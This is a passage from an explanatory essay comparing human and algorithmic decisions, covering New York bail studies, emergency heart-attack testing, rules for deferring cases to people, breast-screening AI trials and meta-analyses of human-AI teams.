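The comparison also depends on the two judges having similar cases. Suppose the strict judge works a shift with more serious cases, and this causes 24 of her 112 failures. On comparable cases she would have had 88, and the algorithm's lead would shrink from 27 failures to 3. In New York the assumption looks reasonable. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) compares judges only within the same courtroom, shift, weekday, month and year, and checks whether the more lenient judges received different kinds of defendants. The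 check covers only what the files record, so it would miss a clerk sending visibly agitated defendants to one judge if their agitation wasn't recorded.

The other assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the two judges are equally good at using information the algorithm doesn't have, such as something they saw in court. Without it, the comparison isn't fair to the strict judge, because the last row of the table describes a lenient judge and an algorithm working together. The lenient judge had already picked out 100 people to jail, perhaps using such information. Suppose he is unusually perceptive, and an ordinary judge who jailed 100 people would have been left with 150 failures instead of 135. If the algorithm again prevented 50, 100 would remain. The lead over the strict judge would then be 12, and the other 15 of the original 27 would be due to the lenient judge.

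### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, in which judges made about 758,000 release decisions. Their algorithm added together the outputs of many small decision trees to predict failure to appear in court, which they also call "crime" for short. It used only information available to the judge at the bail hearing.

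In a published simulation, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The simulation goes further than the comparison of strict and lenient judges because the algorithm re-sorts all defendants, including those whom even lenient judges jailed. It therefore has to estimate what jailed people would have done from the behaviour of released people with similar files, and the example of the relatives in the courtroom shows how that can go wrong. The comparison between judges is better evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants more accurately than judges do, and the two percentages are better read as estimates of how large the gains could be.

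Rambachan (2024) raises a different objection in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*. The bail study pools the decisions of all judges and compares the pool with one algorithm. Rambachan argues that this supports conclusions about judges' mistakes only if all judges share the same aims, those aims do not vary with the defendant's characteristics, and all judges have equally useful private information. None of these assumptions is very plausible. For example, some judges are surely more reluctant than others to jail a 17-year-old.

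### Mistakes that no preference explains

Rambachan shows that, without further assumptions, nobody can prove from court records that a judge predicts badly, because any pattern of decisions could come from unusual aims or very good private information. Two restrictions make a test possible. The first is an assumption that some recorded facts, such as past failures to appear, matter to the judge only as clues to risk. The second is a limit on how risky the jailed defendants could have been, which researchers can derive from the outcomes of similar defendants whom more lenient judges released.

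Suppose that out of 100 defendants with low-risk files, lenient judges release 90, of whom 9 fail to appear. The other 10 might all have appeared or all have failed to, so between 9 and 19 of the 100 would fail to appear if all were released. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 70 out of 100, of whom 6 fail to appear, so at most 13 of the 30 she jails, or 43%, would have failed to. Suppose she also releases some defendants of the same race and age with high-risk files, and half of them fail to appear. She is then releasing people whose average risk is 50% while jailing people whose average risk is at most 43%. No single risk threshold can explain both choices, even if she had private information, because whatever she knew about each person, everyone she released should have been below her threshold and everyone she jailed above it.

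Rambachan and Ludwig ran this test on the 25 judges who had heard the most cases (at least 5,000 each, and 243,118 in total). They repeated it under four assumptions about which characteristics a judge might care about for their own sake.

| What the judge may care about, apart from risk | Judges failing the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

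These percentages amount to between five and eight of the 25 judges. They include a correction for chance, because testing 25 judges will flag one or two by luck. Without the correction, about half of the judges fail. The judges who failed treated the safest and the most dangerous defendants too much alike. Their largest errors all concerned defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. In the middle of the range, every judge's decisions passed.

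The paper claims that "at least 20%" of New York's judges make systematic mistakes. Its test detects only errors that no permitted aim or hidden information could explain, so a judge who passes may still predict poorly. But the claim is based on 25 busy judges out of the 265 in the data, and the others may be better or worse.

The 2022 draft of Rambachan's paper estimates what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed, using the worst result for society that the data allow. Replacing these judges only for defendants at the two extremes of risk was never worse than leaving them alone, and improved this worst-case result by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case could make it up to 25% worse, depending on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone who would have come to court. Rambachan and Ludwig found no gain or a loss across a wide range of assumptions about how bad that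 is. The bail study's 24.7% gives quite a different impression, even though both analyses use the same records. Most of the difference comes from how much benefit of the doubt a judge gets about her aims and her private information.

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Ludwig is an author of both the bail study and the report behind Rambachan's New York results. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of the bail study's authors, also disclose that a non-profit, the Criminal Justice Agency, paid the University of Chicago Crime Lab to help build a release algorithm for New York. Replication by a group with no such tie would be useful, though the tie is no reason to reject the results.

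### Testing for heart attacks

Medicine has one advantage over bail for this kind of study. A jailed defendant cannot abscond, but an untested patient can still have a heart attack, and hospital records or the register of deaths may show it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study relies on such records.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer used 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. In 2.9% of visits, doctors ordered a stress test, which makes the heart work harder under observation, or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries of the heart to look for a blockage. Of those tested, 14.6% later had a stent (a small tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery. The model predicted this result from 16,405 facts known at the start of the visit. They used the model only to pick out groups of patients, among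 visits kept out of its training, and then looked at what had happened to them, rather than assuming that the model was right when it disagreed with a doctor.

The comparison is simple for tested patients, because their results are known. Testing the fifth of patients with the lowest predicted risk cost $1.35 million per year of life gained, compared with $46,000 for the fifth with the highest. Overall, the tests cost about $90,000 per year of life gained, which many health economists would accept. But with a limit of $150,000 per year, 62% of the tests were not worth doing.

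The researchers counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of a heart attack among untested patients in the next 30 days. Under common clinical rules, doctors should consider testing when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% in the group with the highest predicted risk and 6.8% in the next group. These two groups made up less than 1% of untested patients. The count would have missed events treated at other hospitals, so the true rates may be higher.

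Perhaps the doctors knew that these patients were in danger but judged them too frail for treatment. Even so, according to the study, anyone with a suspected blockage should at least get an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an electrocardiogram, 4.3% had one of these events. That rate is lower than for high-risk untested patients in general, which suggests that the doctors had some sense of who was at risk. But it is still more than twice the clinical threshold, so the doctors seem to have missed the risk altogether in these cases.

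The study also compares triage teams, much as strict judges can be compared with lenient ones. Some teams at the triage desk, where nurses first assess patients, send more people for testing than others, and which team a patient meets is largely chance. On average, arriving during a shift that tested more made no detectable difference to health. Among the highest-risk fifth of patients, however, deaths within a year were about 2.5 percentage points (roughly a third) lower on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least.

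That last estimate is hard to take literally. In the paper's example, a high-risk patient who arrives on a Monday evening has a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts that test most and a 16.8% chance on the shifts that test least. If three extra tests per hundred patients prevented two or three deaths, nearly every extra test would have saved a life. A second model in the paper finds much larger differences between shifts, which would make the effect less extreme. But teams that are quick to suspect a heart attack may also provide better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better general care would have helped low-risk patients too. This is only partly convincing, since the sickest patients have the most to gain from good care of any kind. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The study also gives a very wide range for the number of patients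 who should have been tested but were not, from 16% to almost 100% of the number tested.

Doctors whom insurers pay for each test have a reason to test more patients, but that would not explain why doctors at the same hospital also failed to test high-risk ones. They would test low-risk patients while overlooking high-risk ones only if they predicted risk badly or had some aim that the study missed. The researchers' best model of the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, while their best model of the test results used 224. Doctors weighted the facts they used fairly sensibly but ignored many small clues, and they tested too many patients with chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer again found many wasted tests and many untested high-risk patients in insurance records for 4.4 million Medicare visits, which are less detailed than the hospital's records.

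### Aims that the label leaves out

A defendant who looks after three children alone is more likely than most people to miss a hearing, but jailing her would also do more harm. Suppose a judge who knows both things sends her home and she fails to appear. A study that counts only failures to appear will record a mistake, even though the judge did not misjudge the risk.

Researchers have tried to meet this objection by measuring a broader outcome, as the bail study did when it checked each category of crime. Rambachan and Ludwig found that at least 64% of the judges failed their test when it counted a new arrest as well as a failure to appear, and at least 20% failed when it treated failure to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate concerns. They also point out that an unrecorded circumstance threatens their result only if it raises both risk and the harm of detention, or lowers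 both. The mother of three is such a case. But to explain the whole pattern, circumstances like hers would have to be common among the high-risk defendants whom judges release and rare among the low-risk ones whom they jail. That may happen sometimes, but it seems unlikely to account for thousands of decisions.

A different version of the objection still holds, because whom to detain is partly a political question. The test can show that a judge pursues her own aims inconsistently, but not that those aims are good or that her threshold for detention is in the right place. An algorithm that applied her threshold with perfect consistency would be open to the same objection.

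### Arrest records and real courtrooms

Re-arrest is a worse label than failure to appear because it depends partly on where the police are. Police re-arrested 28.9% of the Black defendants and 22.5% of the white defendants released by the 25 judges, and nobody can tell from the records how much of that gap reflects policing rather than behaviour. The 64% figure above relies on re-arrest, so it is less reliable than the figures for failure to appear. Even those figures are not entirely free of the problem, because the algorithm's inputs include past arrests.

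The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes an examination of the COMPAS risk score in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants. But among people the police did not arrest again, the score had put Black defendants in the high-risk category more often than white defendants.

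Defenders of algorithms reply that judges read the same arrest records. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used the chance assignment of New York's judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct in each racial group, including the people whom judges jailed. It attributes only about a third of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to differences in risk, and the rest to the release decisions themselves. In Rambachan and Ludwig's test, too, most of the judges who failed made their largest errors in cases with Black defendants. Judges' decisions therefore have a serious racial problem of their own, which makes it reasonable to test whether an algorithm would do better, though the data used to train it would still be flawed.

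All the New York results come from simulations in which courts follow the algorithm exactly. Rambachan and Ludwig call this a thought exercise, because in practice the judge still decides. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation changes bail decisions in ways beyond the information in the score. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports a study in which New York's judges were more likely to ignore advice to release when the defendant was Black. The records also end in 2013, and a 2019 New York reform greatly restricted when judges may set bail, so the estimates are based on a different group of defendants from those judges can still jail.

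## How should cases be split between algorithm and person?

A court or clinic can assign some cases to an algorithm and others to a person. As Rambachan's New York estimates showed, replacing judges with an algorithm only at the extremes of risk can be safer than replacing them in every case. How cases are divided can therefore matter as much as whether the algorithm or the person is better on average.

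### A rule for passing cases on

Deferral means that an algorithm passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. This is worthwhile when the machine's expected error cost on the case exceeds the person's by more than the cost of the person's time. Let m be the chance that the machine gets the case wrong, h the chance that the person does, L the harm an error causes and t the cost of one human reading. The machine should pass the case on when

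(m − h) × L > t.

A high m alone does not justify passing cases to a person. If people find the same cases as hard as the algorithm does, passing them on takes up people's time without preventing errors.

Suppose 10,000 cases come in, some easy, some middling and some unusual.

| | Cases | Machine's errors | Person's errors | Human readings per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7,000 | 70 (1%) | 140 (2%) | No errors avoided |
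| Middling | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 120 (6%) | 50 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 120 (12%) | 5.6 |
| All | 10,000 | 530 | 380 | |

If the machine decides the easy cases and people decide the rest, the total falls to 70 + 120 + 120 = 310 errors, and people read only 3,000 cases. The machine should therefore decide seven cases in ten, even though it is clearly worse overall than a person.

In the middling group, 2,000 human readings prevent 40 errors, or one per 50 readings. In the unusual group, 1,000 readings prevent 180, or one for about every 6. If preventing an error is worth 100 readings, people should read both groups. If it is worth only 20, they should read just the unusual cases. Reading only those leaves 350 errors, fewer than the person makes alone, and takes a tenth of the reading. How many readings it is worth to prevent an error is a value judgement, like how many needless biopsies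 to accept to avoid one missed cancer.

Real data can follow this pattern. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a test of software on past mammograms. Alone, the software had a sensitivity of 84.6%, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 93.4%. When the software cleared the scans it rated as normal and radiologists read the rest with its help, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%. Some of that gain may have come from the software's help rather than from splitting the cases.

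The worked example treats all errors as equally bad. When a miss is worse than a false alarm, the threshold for action falls below 50%, and the cases most worth a second look are those near that threshold. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recall is a risk of about 2%. Recalling a woman with a 50% risk has an expected harm of half a needless recall, and sending home a woman with a risk of one in a thousand has an expected harm of 0.05 needless recalls. At a 2% risk, the expected harm is about one needless recall whether the machine recalls the woman or sends her home, so a better-informed person could prevent the most harm in these cases.

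### How a system learns the split

The simplest way to split cases is by a confidence threshold. The machine decides when its score is very high or very low, and people decide the cases in between, as when a platform sends posts with middling scores to a moderator. This method accounts for the machine's chance of error but not the person's. Suppose 200 blurred images get middling scores, and the machine would err on 30% of them and people on 35%. The images go to people, who make 10 more errors than the machine would have made.

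Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, took the person's errors into account as well. They treat human effort as a fixed budget of readings. A planner picks a set S of cases for the machine alone, and a number of human readings k for each case x in the remaining set T, so as to minimise

(sum of g(x) over S) + (sum of f(x, k) over T),

where g(x) is the machine's error on a case and f(x, k) is the human error after k readings. As a shortcut, Raghu and colleagues give every case in T the same number of readings and rank all cases by a triage score, which is the expected human error minus the expected machine error. The machine takes the cases with the highest scores. In the worked example, people who had 10,000 readings to spend could give each of the 3,000 harder cases more than three readers instead of one.

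Researchers tested splitting cases between doctors and an algorithm on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm 4%. Splitting the images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, but far more than average on a small set. Doctors could take that set, with several of them examining each image.

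Human error was harder to estimate than the algorithm's. A rough measure of the algorithm's uncertainty is its score multiplied by one minus the score. This is largest at 0.5, so it suits tasks where false positives and false negatives are equally serious. Raghu and colleagues had no similarly simple measure of how likely a doctor was to misread a given image, so they trained separate models to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors. Dividing the images by these predictions worked better than using the rough measure. The gain was much larger when they ranked images using the errors doctors had actually made. A clinic could not know those errors in advance for a new patient, but the result suggests that better estimates of human error would be useful.

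Some people mind a machine's errors more than a person's, perhaps because a machine's errors are harder to find and correct. Raghu and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the machine's errors by a weight. In the worked example, if the weight is above 2, even the easy cases should go to people if their time is free, because people make only twice as many errors as the machine on those cases. But no weight would justify reassigning to people the eye images on which the algorithm made no errors.

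Another approach, called learning to defer, trains the predictor together with the rule that divides cases between it and a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use samples of an expert's decisions to train a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the classifier or the expert answers. A case counts as an error if whichever of the two it is assigned to gets it wrong. The classifier can then be poor at cases the expert handles well, as long as it is good at the rest.

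A computer cannot easily minimise a plain count of errors, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag replace the count with a smooth measure and prove that it is "consistent", meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the measure leads to the best split.

### When the person decides what to hand over

Sometimes the roles are reversed, and the person chooses which cases the machine handles without reviewing what it does with them. A driver does this by switching on a self-driving system, and a traveller by asking an AI agent to book a flight. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines how to build a machine for this arrangement. The person and the machine each see some facts about a case and miss others, so each treats some cases as identical when they differ. The person compares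 how well she and the machine would do on average across all the cases that look the same to her, and hands those cases over if the machine would do better.

Suppose a traveller has to set the highest price she will pay for a flight. She knows whether a trip is for work or a holiday, but not whether fares are about to rise. The agent has data on fares but cannot tell work trips from holidays. For work trips the right limit is always $600. For holidays it is $200 when fares are steady and $400 when they are about to rise. All four combinations are equally common.

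An agent trained for accuracy on all trips will set the average across holidays and work trips: $400 when fares are steady and $500 when they are about to rise. (The model penalises the square of each error, so the average is the best guess.) On holidays, this agent is off by $200 or $100. The traveller would set $300 for every holiday and be off by $100 each time, so she never uses the agent. An agent trained only on holidays would set $200 and $400, which is exactly right for those trips, and she can set the correct $600 for work trips herself. Together they make no errors, even though the holiday agent tested alone on all trips has twice the average squared error of the general one.

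Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best delegate can outperform the most accurate standalone algorithm by any factor when each works with a person. The machine with the best average score over all cases can therefore be the wrong choice. Finding the best delegate means choosing the set of the person's categories on which the machine should do well, and 30 categories allow about a billion sets. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Efficient methods do exist for special cases, such as when the person or the machine sees only a few facts.

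A designer could instead watch which cases users hand over, retrain the machine on those, and repeat. This often worked quite well in simulations, but it does not always find the best design. In the flight example, a designer who started with the general agent would have no cases to retrain it on, because nobody would use it.

### What makes a split fail

A machine's confidence is based on past cases, but it can still be very high for an unfamiliar one. Suppose the machine in the worked example is confident about 400 of the 1,000 unusual cases and decides them itself. At its error rate of 30%, it makes 120 errors on them, where people would have made 48. Total errors rise from 310 to 382, slightly more than people would make working alone. The clinic may not notice for a long time, because the cases that would expose the problem never reach a person.

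Data on individuals' errors are scarce. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, in a population where 7 women in 1,000 have cancer, sees about 35 cancers. If she misses a quarter of them, the clinic will learn of about nine misses a year, some of them long afterwards. Nine misses are too few to show whether she is weak on dense breasts or on a particular kind of shadow. A system that uses the average radiologist's error rate instead will send some cases to people who are worse at them than the machine. Researchers are working on this problem. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on learning to defer when some of the experts' answers are missing.

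The split also changes people's work. The error rates of 6% and 12% in the example are for people who read every case. Someone who reads only difficult cases may tire sooner or lose the sense of what an ordinary case looks like. In the example, people make 240 errors on the 3,000 cases they receive, a rate of 8%. If the change in their work raised that rate to just above 10%, the split would be no more accurate than people working alone, though it would still save time.

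When people can review only some cases, those ranked below the cut-off get no human attention. Moon and Guha (2026) show in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that when services such as housing for homeless people are allocated by strict ranking, relative gaps between groups can grow without limit as the resource becomes scarcer. The same could happen with human review if one group's cases tended to score lower. This would do little harm if the machine decided those cases correctly, but if the low scores were a mistake, the group would bear most of the errors.

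### Two trials in breast screening

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, and nearly all of these readings find no cancer. Two trials tested different ways to reduce the amount of reading. Both used Transpara, software that gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

In the Swedish trial MASAI, scans that AI scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. In the German study PRAIM, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists instead chose for themselves whether to use AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim report on MASAI by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows that the cancers were unevenly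 distributed across the scores.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These ratios measure cancers found, not errors avoided, so they understate the case for dropping the second reader at low scores, where the first reader has usually found any cancer present.

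The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Under the trial's plan, AI support would count as noninferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if the data ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support narrowly met this test.

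The interval is also consistent with no difference. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the counts were 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The saving in reading is much more certain. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without it, a reduction of 44%. Screening with AI support also found 338 cancers instead of 262, with no significant increase in recalls. Although screening found 76 more cancers, there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have shown up later, for example at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ,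 meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Results from later screening rounds should help to show how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier and how many would never have caused harm.

MASAI tested the split together with two aids for radiologists. They saw the score for every scan, and the software marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Lång and colleagues showed the scores because they expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. The extra cancers detected may be due to the marks and scores, but the trial cannot separate their effect from that of the split.

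Cutting screen reading by 44% does not cut radiologists' total work by 44%, because screening is only part of their job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that in Norway even halving screen reading would have only a low to moderate effect on their total workload, since they spend just 30 to 60 seconds on each scan.

Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers has said that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still has to read each scan. The Spanish trial AITIC, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, went further by testing a strategy in which no one reads the low-risk scans. Scans with scores from 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Each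 of the 31,301 women also had a standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same scans.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy left 19,917 scans unread and cut the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under standard reading. But the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%. The plan allowed an increase of only 5%, so the strategy failed the noninferiority test for recalls.

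That failure may matter less than it seems. The figures imply about 220 more recalls, 30 of which found an additional cancer, so there were about six false alarms for each extra cancer. A clinic that considered a miss 50 times as bad as a needless recall would accept that trade. The test could not weigh the two against each other because it judged recalls and cancers separately. The trade is less attractive if many of the extra cancers were harmless, and the AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

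Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. Eleven were on the unread scans. The software had sent the other 13 cases to radiologists, who did not recall the women even with AI support.

Reading the 19,917 scans twice took 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11 cancers. At 30 to 60 seconds per reading, that is 30 to 60 hours of a radiologist's time per cancer, which many people would consider worthwhile. A better argument for leaving the scans unread is that radiologists could find more cancers by using that time elsewhere, but this holds only if the clinic uses the time that way.

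Eleven is also a minimum, because these figures leave out any cancer that both strategies missed. Nine of the 11 were on tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays taken from several angles, although only 45% of the women had this type of scan. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to check the threshold separately for each type of scan. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers also want more studies of how AI performs on tomosynthesis.

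A clinic can choose a more cautious threshold and save less time. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two forms of triage in which AI replaced the second reader for some scans. One would have cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine screening found, while the other would have cut it by 37% and missed none.

### When a threshold stops fitting

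A score of 7 can mean different things in different versions of a program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one program and found that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. A clinic that updated its software but kept its threshold could therefore unintentionally change which women get a second reader.

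A study of Google's software in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) shows how large such a shift can be. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested the software on 115,973 mammograms, most of them from 2015 and 2016. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3% against 95.2%. (Both sensitivities are low because the study also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later.)

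They also simulated replacing the second reader with the software. Radiologists would have done 46% fewer ordinary readings but 60% more of the arbitration readings that settle disagreements. The researchers counted one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, so the saving in reader time was only 32%.

The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites in London on 9,266 women, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the threshold using the older data, aiming for the software to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After about two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

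The software ranked scans as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods. But the clinics had newer X-ray machines, and the readers had become less likely to recall healthy women. Even in the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of the women scanned on one newer machine, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

Kelly and colleagues responded by recalibrating the software, moving its threshold without retraining the model. Its recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service, two points above the first reader's rate and just within the target. At the other, it fell only to 10%, more than five points above the first reader's rate. They had to rely on recall rates because the women's later outcomes were not yet known, and a recall rate does not show how many recalls are correct. Over about two months, the two services found only 73 cancers, too few for a reliable check on accuracy.

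In London, the shift produced too many alarms, which staff could see within two weeks. If scores instead drifted down in a system like AITIC's, more scans would go unread, and the clinic might not find out until interval cancers appeared. Having people read a random sample of the unread scans would be a weak check because so few of them contain cancers. In AITIC, reading one in twenty would have found about half a cancer on average. Comparing the distribution of scores from month to month, separately for each type of X-ray machine, would reveal a shift much sooner, because every scan adds evidence whether or not the woman has cancer.

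## Do people improve on an algorithm's recommendation?

A court or clinic can have an algorithm make a recommendation on every case and leave each decision to a person, instead of splitting the cases between them. The hope is that the person will catch the algorithm's mistakes and otherwise follow its advice. In experiments, people with such advice do better on average than people without it, but worse than whichever is better alone, the person or the algorithm.

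### What the person has to add

Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone. Suppose a doctor and an algorithm each judge whether 100 patients have a disease. The algorithm judges 80 of them correctly, and the doctor alone would judge 70 correctly. They disagree on 30 patients. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases, the algorithm in 20 and the doctor in 10.

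If the doctor always follows the algorithm, she gets 80 right. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, she gets 70. If she could override it only for the 10 patients she gets right and it gets wrong, she would get 90. In practice she might override it 12 times. If 8 of these overrides are right, she gets 84. If she picks the 12 at random from the disagreements, only about 4 will be right, and she gets about 76.

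In general, for a yes-or-no question,

accuracy with overrides = accuracy of the algorithm + d × (2q − 1),

where d is the share of cases she overrides and q is the share of those overrides that are right. Overrides help only if q is above one half. (If one error is worse than the other, the break-even point moves, as the threshold for recall does in breast screening.)

Complementarity therefore requires the doctor to know something the algorithm does not. Otherwise there would be few cases in which she is right and it is wrong. She must also know when to rely on it, or she will discard its good advice along with the bad.

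### How people lose the gain

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews two opposite tendencies. The first is automation bias, which leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alarm. Earlier studies found more of this bias when tasks were complex or time was short, and less when people had to answer to others for their decisions.

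Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people stop listening to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In the example above, the algorithm is wrong about one patient in five, so the doctor will soon see it fail. If she then ignores it, her accuracy falls back to 70 percent. Some people knowingly give up accuracy for some control over the output, and giving them a little control makes them more willing to use the algorithm.

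De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as diagnosis and flying, where there is already a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Such forecasts are often wrong, whether a person or an algorithm makes them, so users have many opportunities to lose faith in the algorithm.

A person can also make a mistake by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one in ten patients like this one has cancer, and a certain kind of shadow on the scan is nine times as common in people with cancer as in people without it. The odds of cancer start at 1 to 9, and the shadow raises them to 1 to 1, so the doctor puts the risk at 50%. Software used to analyze the same scan also gives a risk of 50%. If she treats this as new evidence, she may multiply the odds by nine again and get 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the software relied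 on the same shadow, the risk is still 50%. Its estimate would justify 90% only if it were based on independent evidence, such as a blood test.

### The average over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the results were on different scales, the researchers expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

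People and AI together did better than people alone, by an effect size (g) of 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone did better.

One of the pooled studies illustrates both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI system was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The formula above gives this result if people overrode the AI on a fifth of the reviews and were right in 40% of those cases. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people and the AI together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.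 This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the pooled results.

The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better (+0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since there were only 34 results for creation tasks, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. One possible reason is that creative work is easy to divide, since a person can supply the idea and a machine can fill in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

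Courts and clinics mostly make decisions of the first type, so the discouraging result is the more relevant one for them. But it matters only where the machine could decide alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, the practical question is whether advice improves that person's decisions, and the 0.64 figure suggests that it usually does.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, so they are now partly of historical interest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error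 overlap, so it may not have grown.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Individual results are likely to contain errors, but only a systematic error could have reproduced the earlier pattern by accident. Experiments in which people and AI divided the work had better results, as the 2024 analysis had led its authors to hope, but those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

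### Doctors and language models

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues found that an algorithm's predictions did not, on average, improve professional radiologists' decisions unless the radiologists also had contextual information. This fits the first condition for complementarity, because a radiologist who has only the scan that the software has already read may have little to add to its prediction.

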